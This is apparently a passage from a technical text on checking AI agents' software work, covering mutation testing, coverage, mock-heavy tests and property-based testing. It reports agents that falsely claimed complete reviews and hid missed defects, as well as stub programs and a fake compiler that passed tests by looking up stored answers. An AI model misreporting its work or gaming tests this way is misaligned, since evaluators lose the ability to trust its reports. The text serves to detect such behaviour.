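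Agents opened every file in the remaining 366 runs. Even if all of those agents claimed a complete review, only 366 of the 775 such claims, or 47%, would be true. Without the agent's report, the estimated chance of a complete review would be 32%, so the claim is only weak evidence.

The false claims also hid real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 77%, so an admission of unfinished work is worth taking seriously.

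These rates may not hold for finished programs. Reviewing files differs from building software, and Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They suggest that training may reward agents for reports that sound complete, since a grader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the work was done. If so, reports lose value for the same reason as visible tests, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

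An agent's report is still useful as a list of claims to check. For example, an evaluator can confirm the claim "all tests pass" by running the tests on the delivered version. A report is easier to check if it names that version, describes the conditions of each test and lists what the agent did not verify.

AI can do some of the checking. When Yang and colleagues just asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. With a procedure based on the kinds of errors they had found, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Both times, the model had the full record of the agent's work. Someone who has only the program and the report has to test the program.

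## Coverage and mutation scores as checks on the tests

Agents usually deliver tests along with their programs, and "all tests pass" is one of their easier claims to confirm. But the evaluator still doesn't know whether those tests would have failed on a program that didn't work. Two standard checks for this are coverage and mutation scores. Both help find weak tests, but a facade can score 100% on both.

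### Testing a shipping fee

Suppose an online shop charges $5 for shipping, and nothing on orders of $50 or more. An agent writes this:

```
fee = 5
if total >= 50:
    fee = 0
return fee
```

*Line coverage* is the fraction of executable lines that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the same fraction for branches, the possible outcomes of each decision in the code. The shipping code makes one decision, whether the total is at least 50, so it has two branches. A test with an $80 order runs all four lines but only one branch, which gives 100% line coverage and 50% branch coverage. Adding a test with a $10 order raises branch coverage to 100%.

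Suppose the tests also check the results, expecting a fee of 0 for the $80 order and 5 for the $10 order. To get a mutation score, the evaluator makes several mutants, each a copy of the program with one deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant *kills* it, and a mutant that passes every test *survives*. These are the fees that five mutants would charge:

| Version | $80 order | $10 order | $50 order |
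|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Free shipping above 50 but not at 50 | 0 | 5 | 5 (wrong) |
| Free shipping from 51 | 0 | 5 | 5 (wrong) |
| Free shipping below 50 | 5 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) |
| "Free" shipping costs 1 | 1 (wrong) | 5 | 1 (wrong) |
| Ordinary shipping costs 6 | 0 | 6 (wrong) | 0 |

The tests at $80 and $10 have full coverage but kill only three of the five mutants, or 60%. Both survivors move the boundary, and a third test with an order of exactly $50 kills them both. The score is then 100%, but only for these five mutants. A sixth mutant, with free shipping from $49, would survive all three tests, though a fourth test with an order of $49 would kill it.

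Now suppose the tests run the code on the $80 and $10 orders but never check the fee. Coverage is still 100%, but the mutation score is zero, because a test that checks nothing can fail only if the program crashes or hangs. Coverage alone would not distinguish these tests from the useful ones.

Some mutants are impossible to kill. If the shop prices everything in whole dollars, a mutant that gives free shipping on orders above $49 charges the same fee as the original on every possible order. Programmers call this an *equivalent mutant*, and it would be unfair to count it against the tests. (If prices include cents, the mutant wrongly ships a $49.50 order for free, so it is a real fault.) Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, therefore exclude such mutants from the ideal set, which gives

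mutation score = K / (V − E)

where K is the number of killed mutants, V the number of valid ones, meaning that they compile and don't duplicate each other or the original, and E the number of valid mutants that are equivalent.

### Code that nobody wrote

Suppose the shop's specification also sets a $15 charge for shipping abroad. The agent's four lines never check the customer's country, yet the three tests still reach 100% coverage and kill all five mutants in the table. Coverage measures only the lines that exist, and mutants are altered copies of those lines, so leaving out the rule for foreign orders lowers neither score.

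A facade can score high on both coverage and mutation testing. A checkout page that displays "Order confirmed" and a fixed order number might need ten lines of code. One test that places an order and checks the message and the number would run all ten lines and probably kill every mutant, even though the shop would have no record of the order. A real checkout with thousands of lines, including code for declined cards and lost connections, would rarely get near 100% on either measure. A stub can therefore reach high scores more easily than a serious attempt, so evaluators should not use these scores to judge functional depth.

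The evaluator can fix this by making the mutants from a trusted reference program that does have the features. For each requirement in the specification, the evaluator makes a copy of that program that violates only that requirement. One copy might charge $5 for foreign orders. If the tests pass on that copy, they don't check foreign shipping, so passing them is no evidence that the agent's program handles it. Once the evaluator adds the missing tests, they will also fail on the agent's program.

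Without a reference program, the evaluator can try the same thing on the agent's own code. The no-op ablation that exposed the unused table libraries is an extreme mutation, since it removes everything a component does. For each requirement, the evaluator looks for the code that meets it and breaks that code. If there is no such code, the feature is probably missing, which the evaluator learns without running any tests.

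### One fault for each requirement

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how well AI agents write tests. It used 165 of the 200 original programs in ProgramBench, which also supplied a large set of tests for each.

First, they had an agent turn each program's tests into a written specification. For every section of the specification, they picked six tests. For each test, they asked an agent to create a mutant, a version of the original program damaged so that the test would fail because of one broken requirement. They kept the best three of the six mutants and had an agent narrow the damage so that as few other tests as possible would fail. Finally, they had agents write programs and tests from the specification alone, and corrected the specification wherever it had caused a failure.

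This produced an average of 74 mutants per program. Every mutant fails at least one reference test, so none is equivalent to the original program and a perfect score is possible. Most mutants (73%) fail exactly one reference test.

Six models then wrote tests from the specifications, without seeing the original programs. A test is *valid* if the original program passes it, and only valid tests could kill mutants. The models also wrote their own programs from the same specifications.

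| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests that the model's own program passed | Cost of writing tests, per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% | $0.14 |
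| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% | $0.03 |

Nearly all of Opus 5's tests were correct, but they missed almost half of the faults, so a faulty program would often pass every test.

The surviving mutants show what the tests lacked. One mutant of ast-grep, a program that searches code for patterns, ignores every file after the first. Opus 5 killed it with a test that used two files, but it survived GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, which used only one. Another mutant survived both models' tests. It produces a script for the Zsh command shell when the user asks for one for Elvish, a different shell. Opus 5's test did request an Elvish script, but it checked only that the script was long and mentioned the program's commands, which was also true of the Zsh script. The shipping tests had a more serious form of this flaw, since they didn't check the fee at all.

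Unclear specifications don't seem to explain the low scores. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the original program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The number of tests explains more. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. Opus 5 wrote only about 9% fewer, so its remaining problem was which cases it tested and how strictly it tested them.

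Sol's score also rose with reasoning effort, from 31.3% at its low setting to 46.5% at extra-high, while the cost per program rose from $0.45 to $2.40. Opus 5 used an average of only 37 minutes of the six-hour limit. Agents may therefore fall short partly because they decide too early that they have tested enough, as they did when they rebuilt programs for ProgramBench. Pooling different models' tests helped less. The combined tests of Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sol killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus 5 alone, counted the same way.

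Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The contrast between 92% and 55% is less stark than it looks, because the two figures are on different scales. Most of the mutants are narrow faults that a single reference test catches, out of a median of 679 tests per program. Suppose someone threw away half of the reference tests at random. The remaining half would kill 50% of the mutants that only one test catches and at least 75% of the others, which comes to

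0.73 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.75 ≈ 0.57

or at least 57% on average. So Opus 5 did slightly worse than a random half of the reference tests. But the mutants were aimed at those particular tests, which gives the reference suite an advantage that an equally thorough suite by somebody else wouldn't have. Ordinary bugs tend to break more than one thing, so Opus 5's tests would probably catch more than 55% of them. A more direct way to compare building with testing would be to run each model's tests on its own program and count how many of the known failures they find.

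### Why tests of single classes score higher

AI-written tests had much higher mutation scores in other experiments. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes. (A class groups data with the functions that work on it.) With the researchers' own prompt, the average scores ranged from 90% to 96%. With three prompts from earlier research, the lowest average was 84%.

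| | Single classes | *TestSuiteBench* |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The code | A written specification |
| What it tests | One class | A whole program, with a median of about 7,000 lines |
| Mutants | Small changes made by rule, such as replacing + with − | One broken requirement each |
| Tests that count | Suites that ran successfully | Valid tests |
| Best average score | 96.2%, on 7 classes | 55.5%, on 165 programs |

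The kind of mutant probably explains much of the difference. A rule that changes numbers and operators produces many faults like the mutant that charges $6 for ordinary shipping, which any test of a small order will catch if it checks the fee. The faults in *TestSuiteBench* appear only when a test uses a particular feature in a particular way. A single class also has fewer combinations to try, and a model that can read the code can write a test for each decision in it. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since those that tested the classes were older.

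The higher scores also leave out every suite that didn't run. The highest, 96.2%, comes from a DeepSeek configuration whose tests ran on only 7 of the 100 classes. GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort scored 90.2% with the same prompt, but on 78 classes. If a suite that fails to run is counted as killing no mutants, the averages over all 100 classes are about 7% for DeepSeek and 70% for GPT-5.2. That may be too harsh, because some of the failures were trivial to fix. Most of the Claude models' failures came from copying a class name that the prompt had miscapitalized. Still, a mutation score should be reported with the number of suites that ran.

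In a study by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, coverage was almost no help in identifying the better tests. Median line and branch coverage were 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt. Among the suites that ran, the correlation between line coverage and mutation score was only 0.11.

### Do the scores predict real bugs?

Mutants are artificial, but an evaluator wants tests that catch the faults programmers and agents really make. Researchers have argued for years about whether coverage or mutation scores are a good guide to how well tests catch real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect.

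Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. The sets ranged from 3 tests to several thousand. For each set, they measured its coverage and the share of mutants it killed. Sets with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was only low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on one of their two measures.

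The oddest result came from the database HSQLDB, where sets of tests with higher coverage killed a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran, because some tests ran a great deal of code and checked little of it. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised programmers to use coverage to find untested code rather than set a target percentage. But they counted only killed mutants, so their experiment could not show whether mutants are a good substitute for real bugs.

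For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues, including Inozemtseva and Holmes, collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed it. Adding that test did not raise coverage in 258 of the 480 pairs, or more than half.

Just and colleagues found that a suite's ability to catch real bugs was more strongly related to its ability to kill mutants than to its coverage. The relationship with killing mutants held even when coverage stayed the same. They found that 73% of the real bugs were *coupled* to mutants, meaning roughly that a test which kills those mutants also catches the bug. Another 10% would have required new or stronger kinds of mutant, and 17% had no counterpart among the mutants.

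In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues reported that the link between mutation scores and real bugs also largely disappears among suites of the same size, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). Zhao and colleagues repeated the two skeptical studies with tests written by AI. They gave 11 models from 2025, some both with and without extended reasoning, 318 Java methods (functions) that had once contained real bugs. Each model wrote tests for the buggy and the corrected version of every method, for a total of 101,123 tests. A suite detected a bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

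When the models saw the corrected code, both scores helped to show which models wrote better tests. Across models, branch coverage and mutation scores each had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. Both correlations remained strong or nearly strong when the suites had equal numbers of tests. But the 0.86 figures come from only 13 data points, one for each model setting, so the true values could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96. Some settings are the same model with reasoning turned on or off, which further weakens the evidence.

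Within a single model's work, coverage and mutation scores both predicted bug detection poorly. Correlations between coverage and detected bugs were typically below 0.2. This finding matters more to someone judging one artifact, who needs to know whether one agent's tests are any good.

Zhao and colleagues present their results as a departure from the earlier studies, and they explain part of the difference well. The earlier researchers drew tests from a pool for an entire program, so a larger set almost automatically reached more code and caught more faults. The AI models wrote a separate suite for each method, and the number of tests depended mainly on how much there was to test. But the results also conflict less than they seem to. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of tests from a common source, which is closer to comparing several suites by one model, and the 2026 study also found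 weak correlations in that comparison. Its encouraging result came from comparing different models, which the earlier studies did not do.

For a single artifact, the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the score. A score of 60% for the shipping tests is hard to interpret, but if a mutant that gives free shipping only above $50 survives, the evaluator knows to add a test for an order of exactly $50.

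### Tests taken from faulty code

The scores in the 2026 study were much less meaningful when the models saw the buggy version of each method. Coverage then correlated only weakly with the share of bugs detected, even across models.

An example from Zhao and colleagues shows why. A Java method that compares two pieces of text should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" whatever format each is stored in, but the buggy version returned "false" when the formats differed. A model wrote a test requiring "true" when shown the corrected code, and a test requiring "false" when shown the buggy code. Both tests run the code equally well, so measuring coverage would not reveal which one is wrong.

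Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the buggy code. Mutation testing requires all the tests to pass on the original program, so an evaluator would first have to discard any test that exposed the bug.

The shipping code shows how the mutation score could mislead. Suppose the agent wrote "more than 50" where the shop wanted "at least 50", then ran its program to see what shipping costs on a $50 order and put the answer, $5, into a test. With the tests at $80 and $10, coverage is 100%. One possible mutant changes "more than" to "at least", which makes the program correct. The $50 test fails on this corrected program, so the mutant counts as killed and the mutation score goes up.

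An agent that takes its expected answers from its own code is in this position whenever that code has a bug, so an evaluator should find out where the answers came from before looking at the scores.

### Equivalent mutants and cost

Equivalent mutants make scores hard to compare. If a suite kills 80 of 100 mutants and 10 of the others are equivalent, the score is 89% if the evaluator recognizes and excludes those 10, and 80% otherwise. No automatic procedure can recognize all equivalent mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the count equals 10. A mutant that stops when the count is 10 or more behaves identically, but showing this takes some reasoning about the program.

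Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite studies that put the share at 5 to 20%. Wang and colleagues consider it negligible in practice, so they divide by all valid mutants without subtracting the equivalent ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated every mutant that the developers' full set of tests missed as equivalent, which gave 0.4% for HSQLDB and 35% for Apache POI. This also hides real gaps in the developers' tests. *TestSuiteBench* has no equivalent mutants to account for because every mutant in it fails at least one reference test.

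Running the mutants also takes time, because each one needs its own build and a run of the tests. If the tests take ten minutes, 500 mutants take about three and a half days on one machine, and 74 take about half a day. Kiele and colleagues note that calculating a mutation score for Google's two billion lines of code is generally infeasible. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, which accounts for the time wasted on unhelpful mutants, suggests that killing every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable". For example, a mutant that changes the wording of a log message may not be worth writing a test for.

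An evaluator can save most of this work by making fewer, better mutants. Kiele and colleagues showed five models a short Python function and its existing tests, and asked for a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They ran a much larger set of tests to check that the bug was real. On two collections of functions, 88% and 79% of the attempts produced a real bug that the existing tests missed. The figures were 12% and 23% when the models saw the function but not the tests, and 4% and 6% for a traditional tool that makes mutants by rule. The functions were small and had only a few tests each, so the success rate would probably be lower on a large program. Even a few such mutants, though, would give an evaluator specific gaps in the tests to look into.

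AI can also make mutants that are closer to real bugs. Wang and colleagues trained models on mutants that matched known bugs and gave the models similar real bugs as examples. They checked, for 1,991 Java bugs, whether the tests that reveal a bug also detect the generated mutants. The detection rate was 93%, compared with 58% for an earlier AI method. This partly answers the old objection that mutants are unlike real bugs, but a mutant of existing code still cannot represent a missing feature.

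### Tests that replace the real parts

A test can also miss faults because it uses a *mock*, the programmers' name for a stand-in that replaces a real database or service.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 public projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Within the projects where agents were most active, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for other commits, which is a small effect by the usual statistical standard. Within projects with less agent activity, the difference was negligible. People may also have used AI for some of the other commits without leaving a trace. Hora and Robbes did not count the bugs that mocks hid, so their figures show that agents have a mild tendency to add more mocks but not how much harm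 this does.

Neither coverage nor a mutation score reveals the problem. Suppose the to-do app's Save function writes to a database table called "items", but the real table is called "tasks". The agent's mock accepts any table name, and the test checks that Save tried to insert "Buy milk" into "items". This test runs every line of the function. It also kills the mutants that save an empty text, use a different table name or never contact the database. Both scores are 100%, but Save fails the first time a person uses it.

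A mutation outside the program's code can expose this. The evaluator switches off the real database and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them depends on the database.

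## Testing general properties on generated inputs

The shipping tests missed a misplaced boundary until somebody thought to try an order of exactly $50. In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that the code should follow, and a program tries hundreds or thousands of inputs to find one that breaks it.

### Generator, property and check

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool of the same name for testing Haskell programs. A test in this style has three parts. The *generator* produces inputs, such as random lists of whole numbers. The *property* is a general rule, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original list". The *check* compares the program's output with the rule for each input, serving as the oracle. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default, starting with small ones, and prints the first that breaks the rule.

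That input is often long and messy, so newer tools simplify it by *shrinking*. They remove or reduce part of the input, run the test again, and keep the change if the test still fails. Suppose a sorting function drops duplicate numbers and first fails on the list 17, −4, 903, 17, 2. Removing three numbers leaves 17, 17, which still fails, and reducing those gives 0, 0, which is simple enough for a programmer to see what is wrong. Claessen and Hughes describe an early form of shrinking that Andy Gill, a QuickCheck user, added to the tool. Hypothesis, a widely known Python library, shrinks failing inputs automatically. In 2026 its creator, now at the testing company Antithesis, helped release a similar library for Rust, the language used for Anthropic's C compiler and the new version of Bun.

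### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the tester checks only that the output is in order. A stub that always returns an empty list would pass no matter how many random inputs the tester tried, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

The stub fails the rule "the output contains the same items as the input" on the first non-empty list. But that rule isn't enough by itself either, because a function that returns its input unchanged would pass.

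The exact wording of a rule matters too. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty sorting function that keeps only one copy of each number. This function would pass one of the sample rules that Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave their AI agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, because the rule compares which values occur before and after sorting but not how often.

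| Sorting function | Output is in order | Same values occur | Each value occurs equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns an empty list | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Returns the input unchanged | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Drops repeated numbers | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sorts correctly | Passes | Passes | Passes |

For a list of numbers, the rules in the second and last columns together allow only one output, so a function that satisfies both on every input sorts correctly. Few programs have such a complete set of rules. A compression tool, for instance, should restore every file exactly, but a fake tool that stores each file unchanged also does that. The tester needs another rule, perhaps that a file of a million zeros must get much smaller.

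More inputs cannot make up for a weak rule. A quick way to find weak rules is to try them on a stub that does nothing, like ProgramBench's dummy program.

### Rules for whole applications

Compressing a file and then restoring it is a *round trip*, in which one operation should undo another. Maaz and colleagues' agent used this kind of check to find a bug in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services. One function splits a collection into chunks, and rejoining the chunks should give the original collection, but the function kept returning the first chunk.

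An *invariant* is a rule that should hold at all times, such as "the number of open tasks shown equals the number of tasks in the list". Invariants suit applications because the tester can check them after every click.

A fault may depend on what a user did earlier, so a tool for testing applications has to generate sequences of actions as well as data. This is called *stateful* testing. In an example from Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, a test performs the same random operations on a real database on disk and on a simple model that keeps the same values in memory. The test fails if the two differ.

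For the to-do app, the model can be an ordinary list of the items that should exist. The actions are adding, editing and deleting an item, reloading the page, and restarting the server. The rule "what is saved can be read back after a restart" means that after every restart the app must show exactly the items in the model. Checking this can reveal that a deleted item comes back after a restart, even if adding, deleting and restarting each work when tested alone. The failure might first appear after 40 random actions, and shrinking could reduce these to three: add an item, delete it, restart.

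The same approach can test for Ana and Ben's conflict. The generator opens two browser sessions and treats opening, changing and saving an item as separate actions, so that both users sometimes have the same item open. The test can then check that no saved change disappears without a warning. An app can satisfy this rule by merging the changes or rejecting Ben's save, but it breaks the rule if it silently replaces "Buy oat milk" with "Buy milk".

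*Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) used hundreds of randomly generated interactions to test versions of TodoMVC, a sample to-do app that programmers have rebuilt in many web frameworks. The paper gives the share of versions with problems as "more than a third" in one place and "almost half" in another, and Wickström (2026) recalls it in *There and Back Again* as more than half. Even by the lowest figure, faults were common in small, polished to-do apps before agents were writing them.

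O'Connor and Wickström distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, a safety property might require that nobody reaches the finances page without logging in, but an app with no finances page also satisfies it. A liveness property, such as requiring that a disabled menu eventually becomes available again, is harder for a facade to satisfy because the app has to do something.

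But a tester can't rule out that the menu will eventually return, since it might come back just after the test ends. Quickstrom therefore lets the tester set how many states of the app to examine before concluding that the menu has failed to return. Some rules about good outcomes also have a loophole. The BugBash podcast suggests checking that a loading spinner eventually disappears. This rule is useful for an app that loads data, but a page that never shows a spinner would also pass.

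### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of the inputs from a generator would make the program fail. Each test then misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* tests finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The choice of generator can matter much more than the number of tests. For example, the faulty shipping code charges $5 on an order of exactly $50, and the property being tested is the shop's own rule. If the generator picks whole-dollar orders from $0 to $200, all equally likely, one order in 201 exposes the fault, and 100 tests have a 39% chance of finding it. If the generator picks amounts in cents over the same range, the chance falls to 0.5%. A tester who knows that boundaries cause faults can put half of the orders within ten cents of $50, which raises the chance to 91%.

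The same formula gives a limit on how often the program fails when no test has found a failure. If (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* independent tests with no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

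| Tests | Chance of finding a fault that affects 1 input in 1,000 | Limit on the failure rate if no test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

This limit applies only to inputs from that generator, in the proportions it produces. For example, Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. They generated random lists and discarded those that weren't in order. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, so in one run only 19 of the 100 tests used a list with more than one item. Those 19 successes show only that the failure rate for these longer lists is below about 15%, not 3%.

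In another experiment by Claessen and Hughes, over 95% of the relevant tests covered an easy special case. Replacing the generator reduced that share to 20–25%. They warn of a "false sense of security" and advise testers to look at what the generator produces.

### Random programs for compilers

Differential testing works especially well with random inputs, because nobody has to know the right answers in advance. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, one of the two generators that Regehr used on Anthropic's C compiler. Csmith generates a random C program, and a script compiles it with several compilers, runs the results and compares their output. If two of three compilers agree, the third is probably wrong. Each program prints a single number calculated from the final values of its variables, so a mistake in compiling almost any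 part of the program can change the output.

The difficult part is generating random programs that have only one correct result. The C standard lets a compiler do anything with a program that performs any of 191 kinds of operation, such as adding two numbers whose sum is too large to store. Two perfect compilers could produce different results for such a program, and the test would report a bug that doesn't exist. Csmith avoids these operations by analyzing each program during generation and adding safety checks, which is a large part of why Csmith is about 40,000 lines long.

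In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and they concluded that fixed test suites were inadequate. But adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own tests raised its line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%. The existing tests had already run most of the lines the random programs reached, but not in the combinations that caused failures.

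A vote fails if the compilers all make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, but this may not hold for AI-written programs. If one model writes two versions of a program for comparison, both could contain the same misreading of the specification, so an existing reference program is safer. When no such program exists, a simple, slow version can help. Claessen and Hughes found three bugs by comparing two methods of solving logic problems, one much easier to program than the other.

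In Regehr's results, 14 of 101 random programs originally failed. At that rate, ten random programs would have had a 78% chance of exposing a fault. After the repairs, about 200,000 tests from each generator passed without a failure, which puts the failure rate below roughly one in 67,000, but only for programs from that generator.

That is a strong result for one kind of program. The version of Csmith described in 2011 did not generate text strings or functions that call themselves, so it could not reveal mistakes in those features. Nearly all of the compiler's failures on SpecBench's held-out tests came from accepting invalid programs, and Csmith would not have revealed these because it generates only valid ones. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that a generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, even though bugs remain in the compiler. After Csmith had almost stopped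 finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more.

### Why stored answers fail

The fake C compiler in SpecBench passed 97% of the visible tests by looking up stored outputs. This doesn't work on new random inputs, because no table can hold enough of them. For example, ten lowercase letters can form about 141 trillion different to-do items, so if the generator picks among them at random, a table with a million stored answers covers about one test in 141 million.

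A table can still answer inputs that come up often, such as the empty list, which is another reason to check how many of the tests are trivial. A table also works if the generator always produces the same sequence. Random generators start from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same inputs, so the evaluator should choose a seed the builder has not seen.

Random inputs do not rule out every kind of cheating. A "compiler" that passed every program to GCC would give correct answers on every test. An agent that knows the rules can also look for weak ones, as the fake compression tool illustrates.

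### How well AI writes these tests

People find it hard to think of good properties, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI. Maaz and colleagues used an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 to read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, propose properties, test them, and decide which failures were real. It wrote 984 bug reports for $5,474. One concerned a function in the numerical library NumPy that should never return a negative number but sometimes did, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

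Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be bugs worth reporting. Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per valid bug, and the same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. Both estimates could be too low, because the 50 reports came from the 80% that the model rated highest. The reviewers also often disagreed before discussing their verdicts. Under a stricter ranking, 18 of the 21 top reports were valid bugs.

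These figures show how often the agent's reports were correct, but not how many bugs it missed. To measure that, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. They chose bugs that the libraries' own tests did not catch and that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. Agents had to find the rules in the documentation and write property-based tests. Depending on the model, they found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs.

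Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% of the bugs, but only 39.3% when it was asked just to write a test that fails. It then typically wrote two tests and stopped after exposing one bug. A shorter set of instructions, to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, brought the figure back to about 81%. Jing and colleagues think the request for full coverage made the difference, though their experiment cannot separate its effect from that of using Hypothesis. An evaluator who asks an agent to "find a bug" may get only one, with the rest of the program left untested.

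When property-based tests missed a bug, the generator was often the reason. In a sample of these failures, 31% of the tests discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% used too narrow a range of values.

Python functions are easy to test because a program can call them directly. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried a slightly adapted version of Maaz and colleagues' agent, now running Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs. These included the database PostgreSQL and the compilers GCC and Clang. They filed 180 bug reports:

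| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported the bug | 44 |
| Confirmed as a new bug | 65, of which 23 fixed |
| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |

One of the fixed bugs was in ArangoDB, another database. Its function for replacing text should behave like the equivalent function in Python, and the agent's test compared the two on random text. When the original text was empty, Python returned empty text, but ArangoDB returned a missing value and a warning. Of the 180 reported bugs, 156 were wrong results like this one, which a tool that looks only for crashes would have missed. The other 24 were crashes or hangs.

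The low number of rejections depended on heavy filtering. Naziri and colleagues had an AI agent discard false alarms, and they read and reproduced each bug themselves before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only nine were real faults, so an evaluator should not treat the number of failed properties as the number of bugs.

Specialized tools did better at some jobs. A *fuzzer* feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, usually to make it crash. In 12 hours, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 crashes in the two compilers, while the agent's tests found four, with no crashes in common. On the compilers and PostgreSQL, the agent's tests reached 73 to 85% as many branches as the best fuzzer. That comparison favors the fuzzers, because the agent wrote tests for only 30 features of each program. On the machine-learning library PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same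 50 functions, the agent's tests reached more branches than either fuzzer.

Naziri and colleagues suggest using a fuzzer's inputs to test properties that an AI takes from the documentation. AI can also help write the fuzzer. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a compiler engineer who used OpenAI's Codex to help write one for LLVM.

Ordinary example-based tests remain useful alongside property-based ones. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025), Claude wrote both kinds for 16 small faulty functions. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The sample is tiny, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a person or a model can choose a special case that random inputs seldom reach.

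When testing an AI-generated program, where the properties come from matters as much as how many there are. Naziri and colleagues found that documentation was the main source for 78% of the agent's properties, and code for 14%. Properties drawn from the README help find facades because they test whether each advertised feature exists. Like mutants, properties drawn only from the code miss features that were never built, because those features have no code to base a property on.

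### Where the method struggles

Visual behavior is hard to turn into rules. A test can check that no button lies outside the window or covers another, but it is difficult to write a general rule that would have caught the huge plus sign FastRender drew on Google's home page. Jing and colleagues left display faults out of their benchmark for this reason, along with faults that depend on the order in which network messages arrive.

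When a requirement is vague, a failed test leads to a dispute about what the program should do instead of revealing a bug. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found a date function that broke it in some years. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended, because in those cases it gives the date in the older Julian calendar, though they agreed that this was confusing. The rule for Ana and Ben has the same weakness. If the designer wants a later save to overwrite an earlier one, the app that replaces Ana's change is correct and the rule is wrong.

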